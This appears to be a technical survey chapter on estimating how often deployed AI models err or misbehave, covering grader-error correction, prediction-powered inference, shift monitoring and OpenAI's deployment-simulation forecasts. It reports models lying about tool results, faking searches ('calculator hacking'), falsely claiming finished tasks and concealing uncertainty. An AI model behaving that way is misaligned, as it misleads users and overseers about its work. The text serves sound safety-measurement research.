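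Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

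Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, with both right on 75%, only one right on 10%, and both wrong on 15%. If they chose wrong options at random, they would disagree on 10% + ⅔ × 15% = 20% of questions, which happens to equal their error rate. If they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong, they would disagree on only 16%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At that rate, the two models would disagree on only 12%.

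Adding more models may not help much. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Adding models may not help much in forecasting either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

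Shared errors also bias estimates that use one model's answers as a stand-in for the truth. Kim and colleagues found that a model used this way overrates less accurate models, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given, and underrates more accurate ones, because it rejects right answers that it would have missed. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the tested model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model to create the stand-in, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It reports better estimates than earlier methods on a range of datasets, but the stand-in can still include the tested model's confident errors.

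### Changes that the signal misses

A threshold can also fail because the scores shift. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained a probe to detect when a model has processed enough of a video to answer a question. On a new benchmark, the probe was right 13.8% of the time with the old threshold and 86.8% with one chosen for the new data. Temperature scaling couldn't fix this, because it doesn't change any predictions at a fixed threshold. A correction for label shift couldn't either, because it starts from the share of positive predictions, which the bad threshold had already distorted. Average thresholded confidence also applies an old threshold to new data, so it runs the same risk.

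Some changes hardly affect the signal. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* tested an estimate that adjusts for observable differences between old and new mathematics problems. One new set mostly changed the numbers in the old problems, and the other changed the reasoning needed to solve them. The estimates were too optimistic for both sets, but more so for the second, where a problem can look much like the original but need a different solution.

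## Correcting and monitoring an estimate with a few fresh labels

An estimate made without labels can miss a change that hardly affects the signal, but even a few labels can help reveal it. Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot deceives people. A language model grader, which labels each reply deceptive or honest, has flagged 12% of 20,000 replies as deceptive, and experts have time to check 200. The experts' labels alone give a noisy estimate, while the grader's 12% is precise but biased because the grader makes mistakes. Whether the company can combine the two depends largely on where the 200 replies come from.

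### Undoing the grader's errors

Let s be the grader's sensitivity, the share of deceptive replies that it flags, and c its specificity, the share of honest replies that it doesn't flag. If π is the true rate of deception, the share of replies flagged is

r = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model graders. They also show that the raw flagged share is too high when the true rate is below a certain threshold, which is 20% for this grader, and too low when it is above.

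The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity in deployment is 0.90, the true rate is 0.02 / 0.70 = 2.9%. At 0.88, false alarms would account for all the flags, and below that the formula gives a negative rate. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which corrected the results of a grader that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate came from just three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

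Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected estimate. With n graded replies, and error rates estimated from m₀ honest and m₁ deceptive labelled replies, it is

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − π)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

If the company's 200 labels cover 100 honest and 100 deceptive replies, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, and about 95% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels, the company would label about 157 honest replies and 43 deceptive ones, which would lower the standard error to 2.3 points.

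But if experts labelled 200 random replies from deployment and ignored the grader, the standard error would be 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat a plain average of the same number of human votes. A grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% on both to do so. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another chat benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction is mainly useful because it lets a company reuse labels it already has from another setting.

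### The same calculation under label shift

Reusing old labels is valid under label shift, when deception becomes more or less common but the grader's error rates stay the same. In an earlier example, 80% of deceptive replies and 10% of honest ones looked suspicious, and suspicious replies rose to 45% of the total. The formula gives (0.45 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 50%, which matches that example's estimate under label shift.

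The method that Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2018 extends this to any number of labels. It uses a confusion matrix C, in which each entry is the chance of one prediction given one true label, and in effect solves

(share of each prediction in deployment) = C × (share of each true label in deployment)

This has a single solution only if C is invertible. With two labels, it reduces to the equation for r above, and the condition means that the grader must flag deceptive and honest replies at different rates. We can also use the new base rate to calculate the share of flags that are right, which in the company's case is 0.80 × 9.3% / 12% = 62%.

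The assumption often fails when the labels come from a different model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. One grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its value of s + c − 1, which is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened this gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

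The correction amplifies errors because it divides by s + c − 1. When that number is 0.1, an error of one point in the flagged share becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends checking s + c − 1 for every model before sharing error rates between them, but the shared correction can be wrong even when the models pass this check. On mathematics questions, the two models passed and were almost tied, yet the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind.

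Reusing error rates from one labelled sample saves the expense of labelling another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated its grader's error rates from 164 pairs of review comments and applied them to pairs written by two humans, although the 164 included no such pairs. The paper calls the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that every updated version of an agent needs its own labelled sample, since an update may change the agent's style and therefore the grader's mistakes.

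### Prediction-powered inference

If the experts can label replies from the new setting, the company doesn't need to assume anything about the grader's error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the grader's average on the unlabelled replies and correct it by the grader's average error on the labelled ones. Write f(x) for the grader's verdict on reply x and y for the expert's label, with 1 meaning deceptive and 0 honest. With N unlabelled replies x̃ and n labelled ones,

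estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃) + (1/n) Σ (y − f(x))

Suppose the grader flagged 24 of the 200 labelled replies, including 10 honest ones, and missed 4 deceptive ones. The average of y − f(x) is (4 − 10) / 200 = −0.03, so the estimate is 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09, or 9%.

The two averages come from separate samples, so their variances add:

variance = var(f)/N + var(y − f)/n

The first term is tiny because N is 20,000. The standard error is 1.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the 200 labels alone. The gain is small because the grader made 14 mistakes on a sample with only 18 deceptive replies. If it had made 4 mistakes, two of each kind, the standard error would be 1.0 point, matching the precision of nearly 800 labels used alone.

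A poor grader doesn't bias the result. On average, the first term equals the grader's mean verdict and the second equals the true rate minus that mean, so the mean cancels out. For example, a grader that flags everything gives 100% + (9% − 100%) = 9%. But a poor grader can add noise. With a grader that flipped a coin for each reply, the standard error would be 4.1 points, twice as large as without a grader.

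Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight λ that sets how far to rely on the grader:

estimate = (mean label) + λ × (grader's mean on unlabelled replies − grader's mean on labelled replies)

With λ = 0 the grader has no influence, and with λ = 1 this is the original estimate. The data determine the best λ, which is about 0.55 for the company's grader and lowers the standard error to 1.6 points. If the grader had flagged 15% of the unlabelled replies instead of 12%, the experts' sample would probably have contained too few suspicious replies by chance, and the estimate would have risen from 9% to about 10.7%.

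### When the labels come from the old setting

The cancellation works only if the labelled and unlabelled replies come from the same population. Suppose the company's labels came from a test designed to provoke deception, in which half the replies were deceptive. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, the grader would flag 42.5% of the test replies, so the average of y − f(x) would be +0.075. Prediction-powered inference would then estimate 12% + 7.5% = 19.5%, about twice the true rate.

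The table compares the methods when the grader flags 12% of deployment replies. In the last two columns, the labels come from the old setting.

| What differs between the old setting and deployment | True rate in deployment | Confusion-matrix correction | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Deception was more common before (50%) | 9.3% | 9.3% | 19.5% |
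| Specificity has fallen from 0.95 to 0.90 | 2.9% | 9.3% | 7.7% |

With fresh labels, both methods would be right on average in every row. Lee and colleagues simulated the kind of shift in the second row and found that their correction stayed unbiased while prediction-powered inference did not. Neither method can detect the change in the third row from old labels.

Fresh labels also have to be a random sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a reply's chance of being labelled depends on the unseen outcome, every method tested is biased, including a plain average of the labels. This could happen if experts checked only replies that users had complained about. When the chance depends only on something the company has recorded, such as the reply's length, importance weights can correct for it. Song and colleagues also warn against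 "double-dipping", which means tuning the grader on the same labels later used to correct it. The grader then looks more accurate on those replies than it really is, and the interval is too narrow.

A third complication arises when earlier results influence which cases people label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most applications to AI evaluation assume this doesn't happen, and it develops a method for ranking models when earlier votes determine which pair people compare next.

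### How much language-model graders add

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that when all the data come from one population, prediction-powered inference is at least as precise in large samples as the confusion-matrix correction. For yes-or-no labels, no standard method beats prediction-powered inference with the best λ. They tested this on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, giving each method the human votes for 10% of the comparisons. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 graded the rest.

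The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned version, 0.35 to 0.44 with the original, and 0.76 to 0.96 with the confusion-matrix correction. The last are nearly useless for a number between 0 and 1. Intervals from the raw grades were narrow, but in half of the six tests they never contained the true win rate. The 41 to 49 human votes in each test would alone give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so these graders seem to have added little or nothing.

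That is plausible, given how often graders and people disagree about chatbot replies. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with the human vote in 68% of comparisons. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that a grader is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human ones is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The company's grader only just passes, at 0.41.

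Arawjo also warns against skipping the correction because agreement is high. In simulations that ran significance tests on raw grades, the risk of a false finding was highest, for many measures of agreement, when the grader and humans agreed almost perfectly. This may be because such a grader has little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

The tuned method doesn't fully correct for a bad grader either. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its 95% interval excluded the true value.

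### Evaluating several models together

A company choosing between several detectors can learn more from the same labels by analysing the detectors together. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) represents each case as a point whose coordinates are the classifiers' scores. If the classifiers are reasonably accurate, deceptive and honest replies form two clusters, and unlabelled replies help to locate them.

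The method starts with a rough guess at each unlabelled reply's label. It estimates the shape of each cloud, uses the shapes to update the probability that each reply is deceptive, and repeats these two steps. Labelled replies keep their labels. The analyst then draws labels for the other replies from the final probabilities and treats them as real when calculating each classifier's accuracy, AUROC or calibration. The analyst repeats this for many draws and averages the results.

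Shanmugam and colleagues tested this method on hospital records, online comments, molecules and two kinds of text classification, with 20 to 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Its average error was 5.1 times smaller than with the labelled cases alone and 2.4 times smaller than with the next best method. But unlike prediction-powered inference, it has no term that cancels the model's mistakes. If the clouds mainly separate long replies from short ones, a few labels may not correct them. The method also assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, so it too needs fresh labels.

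### An interval for a single case

Conformal prediction gives an interval for a single case, rather than for an overall rate like the intervals so far. Suppose the grader scores each reply's harmfulness from 0 to 10, and the company wants a range that has a 90% probability of containing the expert's score for the next reply. The company takes 99 labelled replies, measures how far the grader's score was from the expert's on each, and sorts these errors. If the 90th smallest is 1.8, the interval for a new reply is the grader's score plus or minus 1.8.

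The guarantee requires the 99 replies and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee doesn't depend on the grader's quality, but a bad grader makes the intervals wide. For a yes-or-no property, the same approach gives a set of labels, which contains both "deceptive" and "honest" when the case is unclear. Lonkar notes that a related method, conformal risk control, limits an expected loss under similar assumptions.

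The 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 90% of chats are short and 10% are long. The intervals might contain the right score for 94% of short chats and 54% of long ones, which averages 90%. If long chats become 60% of the total, the average falls to 0.4 × 94% + 0.6 × 54% = 70%.

Under covariate shift, importance weights can restore the guarantee. Each labelled case gets its usual weight, and so does the new case. The new case's error is unknown, so it is treated as infinitely large. The analyst sorts the errors from smallest to largest, adds up their weights until they reach 90% of the total, and uses the error at that point. In the example, short chats have a weight of 0.44 and long ones 6, so the errors on long chats largely determine the interval.

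This can take more labels than the company has. With 45 short and 5 long labelled chats, the labelled weights add up to 50, and a new long chat has 6/56 = 10.7% of the total weight. The labelled errors then can't reach 90% of the total weight, so the interval has to be infinitely wide. As with other uses of importance weights, the guarantee also fails if the weights are wrong or if long chats become harder to grade.

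### Detecting a shift, and deciding whether it matters

A company can't keep relabelling everything in case something has changed, so it may first test the unlabelled data for a shift. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared such tests on images. Statistical tests work poorly on raw images, which have thousands of dimensions, so most of the methods first reduce each image to a few numbers. The best method took a classifier trained on the old data and, for each label, compared the distribution of its probabilities on old and new images. It reported a shift if any difference was large enough that it was unlikely to be due to chance.

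Most shifts that such a test detects are probably harmless. With a million chats in each period, a rise in the share of long chats from 10.0% to 10.2% is easily statistically significant. If the chatbot errs in 2% of short chats and 20% of long ones, that increase raises the overall error rate by less than 0.04 percentage points. But the test will miss a harmful shift if the chatbot starts failing on inputs that look the same as before.

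*Failing Loudly* suggests using a few labels to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. The analyst trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, then has experts label the inputs it most confidently identifies as new. If the deployed model does badly on these, the shift may be harmful. This uses scarce labels sensibly, but it measures accuracy on the most unusual inputs rather than on all inputs.

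### Monitoring the error rate itself

A direct approach is to keep labelling a few random cases and raise an alarm when the error rate is too high. But repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. If weekly tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine prediction-powered inference with limits that hold at every time step at once. They define a shift as harmful if the average error rate since deployment exceeds the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. At each step, the monitor receives a few labelled cases and a larger number of unlabelled ones, on which another model supplies the missing labels. It estimates the current error rate as

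η × (error rate on unlabelled cases, by the model's labels) + (error rate on labelled cases, by the true labels) − η × (error rate on labelled cases, by the model's labels)

The weight η does the same job as λ. The monitor has to set it from earlier steps only, because choosing it after seeing the current labels could bias the estimate. It then averages the estimates over time and calculates a lower limit L for the average since deployment, along with an upper limit U for the original error rate. The alarm goes off when

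L > U + tolerance

If the probability that U fails is at most δ₁ and the probability that L ever fails is at most δ₂, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. This holds however the data shift and however bad the model's labels are, as long as the labelled cases at each step are a random sample from that step. Zhang and colleagues set δ₁ + δ₂ to 0.25 in their main experiments. In a test without a harmful shift, the false alarm rate stayed below that test's target of 0.15.

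The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In one experiment, photos became gradually noisier. In the other, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200. The table shows when the alarm went off.

| Task | Harm begins | Prediction-powered alarm | Labels-only alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photos, labels from a larger classifier | 600 | about 760 | about 800 |
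| Noisy photos, labels from the monitored classifier | not stated | about 760 | about 790 |
| Language-model questions | 280 | about 500 | about 530 |

A third monitor, which used no true labels, raised no alarm in the first experiment. The prediction-powered monitor had a modest advantage over labels alone, cutting the delay on the language-model questions from about 250 steps to 220. The advantage was larger with better labelling models. With GPT-4.1, the average alarm came at step 450, compared with 509 for a model with 3 billion parameters. With a fixed η of 1, the smaller model's alarm came at step 528, hardly earlier than with no labelling model.

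Averaging over the whole period since deployment also delays the alarm. Suppose a system errs 5% of the time for 1,000 steps and then 25% of the time, with a tolerance of 5 points. Even with perfect information, the average takes another 333 steps to exceed that tolerance. If the error rate had risen after only 100 steps, the delay would be 33 steps. Zhang and colleagues chose this definition to detect persistent decline, and they cite other methods that monitor the current error rate.

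Rare misbehaviour is much harder to monitor this way. If a behaviour rises from one reply in 10,000 to one in 1,000, labelling one random reply per step will then turn up only one case per 1,000 steps on average. Even if 200 random replies are labelled and none is bad, we can only say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1.5%.

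## Forecasting how often a model will misbehave after release

A monitor can raise an alarm only after users have encountered the problem. Before a release, the developer has no real conversations with the new model to label, but it usually has millions with the old one. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which gives users' old messages to the new model and counts how often it misbehaves in its replies.

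### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues draw a random sample of user messages from ChatGPT traffic, after software has removed identifying details. For each message, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and language-model graders check each reply for each known kind. The share of replies that the graders flag is the forecast. After the release, the researchers check the forecast by running the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

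Most methods in earlier sections had to assume that the link between the signal and the target property carried over from the reference data. Deployment simulation measures this link directly for the new model, with the prefix as the signal and misbehaviour as the target property. It still assumes that people will bring similar conversations to the new model, and that the model behaves in the simulation as it would in ChatGPT. It also simulates only one reply, so it misses any change in how users respond to the new model. In preliminary tests, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

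The grader's mistakes are harder to see because the same grader labels both the simulated and the real replies. A forecast can perfectly match the rate measured after release while both are wrong about how often the model misbehaves.

The study covers about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 kinds of behaviour it tracks, 11 involve harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the rest involve misleading the user, for example by inventing the results of a tool. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. On 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates, they replaced these with forecasts from an improved simulation.

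### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that every rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The analyst fits a line relating earlier models' scores on these prompts to their real rates, then uses it to turn the new model's score into a forecast. The second method covers only nine of the harmful-content categories.

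The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27 cases (nine categories across three releases). The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category, where every model scored zero, so the method could only predict no change. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

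The forecast rates were also generally close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The correlation between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91 across 60 combinations of behaviour and release.

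That correlation is fairly easy to achieve because some of the behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so any method that identifies the common ones will do well. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the log-scale correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both. The table shows some of the published figures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

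| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The registered test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome. If p is the forecast rate and f is the share of real replies that the grader flagged, the loss per reply is

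loss = −[f ln p + (1 − f) ln(1 − p)]

The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher. The one-sided p-value was 0.66, so the test gave no evidence that the simulation was better overall. Common behaviours carry the most weight in the average loss. Without the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have had the lower average loss.

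An error in that same category initially made the simulation look better. The registered no-change forecast for fabricated facts was 74 per 100,000, but GPT-5.2's real rate was 267.7. Correcting the forecast raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. The comparison with Challenging Prompts favoured the simulation (p = 0.047). However, Williams and colleagues had also corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat the result as confirmation.

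The simulation's error was smaller than that of the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This is partly a result of how the cases are divided. A simulation that is typically off by a factor of 1.5 will be less accurate than a no-change forecast when the rate hardly moves, because the no-change forecast is then almost exactly right. The simulation will usually be more accurate when the rate doubles, because the no-change forecast is then off by a factor of two.

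Before release, a developer has only the forecast to indicate which rates will change. For eight behaviours, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate moved in the predicted direction for five of the eight, and the forecast was closer to GPT-5.4's real rate than GPT-5.2's rate was for four. Based on this small sample, a forecast of a large change is a good reason to investigate a behaviour, but the predicted rate deserves little trust.

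The simulation was better at predicting direction partly because this means comparing the old and new models' simulated rates. If the simulation underestimates both by the same factor, the error cancels. For example, it put GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 37.6 when the real rate was 56.0, and forecast 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying the simulated change to GPT-5.2's real rate gives 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast was. The same adjustment would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the real rate was 110.

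### Where the largest errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of 3.2.

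To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time on prefixes from its own real traffic. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / real rate)

Both rates on prefixes come from simulations with GPT-5.4, so the first factor reflects only the change in conversations between the two releases, and the second reflects only the difference between the simulation and ChatGPT. If the simulation halves a rate and the old conversations double it, the two effects cancel and the forecast will be right by luck.

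The change in conversations caused an error of at most about 2.5 times for any behaviour. The total error for calculator hacking was 21 times, so the simulated environment must account for a factor of at least 21 / 2.5, or about 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was a mismatch, since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. Such a mismatch could easily affect a behaviour that depends on a browser tool, as calculator hacking does.

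This is good news for the method, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But the split comes from one pair of models, released about three months apart and used for much the same purposes. A model with very different abilities could attract different requests, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such a model.

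Rates also drift from week to week for a single model, and for the typical behaviour this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Updates to the instructions models receive in ChatGPT may explain some of the drift. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of conversation, but concluded that the most recent traffic would probably have been better.

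Applied to the simulation of GPT-5.1, the automated audit would have revealed calculator hacking before that model's release. An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. To rule out new behaviours above this rate, Williams and colleagues had to assume that the audit never misses anything that appears at least 10 times. Their positive evidence for this assumption is the retrospective discovery of one behaviour, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

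### Simulating the tools

An AI agent that writes software may call hundreds of tools in one session, and the results depend on files, networks and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous, since it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model, GPT-5.4, to simulate the tools' responses.

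They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff used its coding agent, Codex. The simulating model could look at the original session, so it could return the recorded answer when the same command came up again. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, search a database of past tool responses, and use read-only access to some network services.

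To measure realism, they showed a second model, the judge, a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. Perfect realism would give 50%. The simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have overlooked the same flaws.

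A more direct check was to simulate GPT-5.4's own sessions and compare the simulated misbehaviour rates with the real ones. OpenAI describes the simulated rates as just about within the error bars. This shows that the simulated tools didn't distort the rates much, but not how well the method would forecast a new model's rates, since the conversations came from people using GPT-5.4 itself. The sample also included only sessions for which OpenAI had a full record of the code.

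### Using old public chats

Outside researchers don't have access to a company's private traffic, but they could use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

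Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. The forecasts correlated with real rates at 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of those rates. When responding to the old conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about its real rate, even though those conversations came from models that predate the behaviour.

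The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours involving tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job. Sheahan and Carroll report that raw errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. They also report an average error of only a factor of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misalignment, so a few rates close to zero probably inflate the 37-fold figure. The poor results are unsurprising because WildChat contains little that resembles modern agents' work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

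External researchers usually can't read a model's private reasoning. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to judge what the model privately believed.

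### Behaviours too rare for the sample

If a behaviour never appears in a simulation, the simulation can only put an upper limit on its rate. If the behaviour has probability p in each reply, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100,000 replies, this chance is 5% when p is about 3 per 100,000, so a developer who finds no cases can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below that. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

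A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If people sent the model a billion messages a day and each were just as likely to cause the failure, it would happen about 100 times a day.

One remedy is to sample risky conversations more often. Suppose a filter picks out the riskiest 1% of prefixes, and 80% of the one-in-ten-million failures occur there. The failure rate among risky prefixes is then 8 in a million, so replaying a million of them would produce about eight failures, instead of the 0.1 expected from a random million. Multiplying the measured rate by 0.01 corrects for the selection. The estimate still misses the 20% of failures outside the risky group unless the developer also samples prefixes from outside it. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions, but note that it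 can't reveal a failure that depends on a new ability and that no old conversation would trigger.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A safe reply to a dangerous prompt reveals little, because the model might give a harmful one on the next attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore study the probability that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour (its "elicitation probability"). If a tester tries each prompt only a few times, one that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts looks the same as one that produces it once in a trillion, although the first is a much stronger warning of misbehaviour after release.

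The largest of these probabilities tends to grow as the number of prompts increases. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues give a prompt with elicitation probability p the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then assume that, among the riskiest prompts, the share S(ψ) with a score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums, gives this shape for the tails of many distributions, though not all. The analyst fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed:

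ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

This means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a probability of misbehaviour above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for the riskiest of 100,000.

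The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the value for one in 1,000 prompts had been 10^−4.5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 0.3%.

Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been extremely far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. When predicting the result for 90,000 prompts from 900,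 the extreme-value method was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

A developer may care more about whether the behaviour will occur at all than about the single worst prompt. If each of n prompts gets one reply, the chance of at least one case is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

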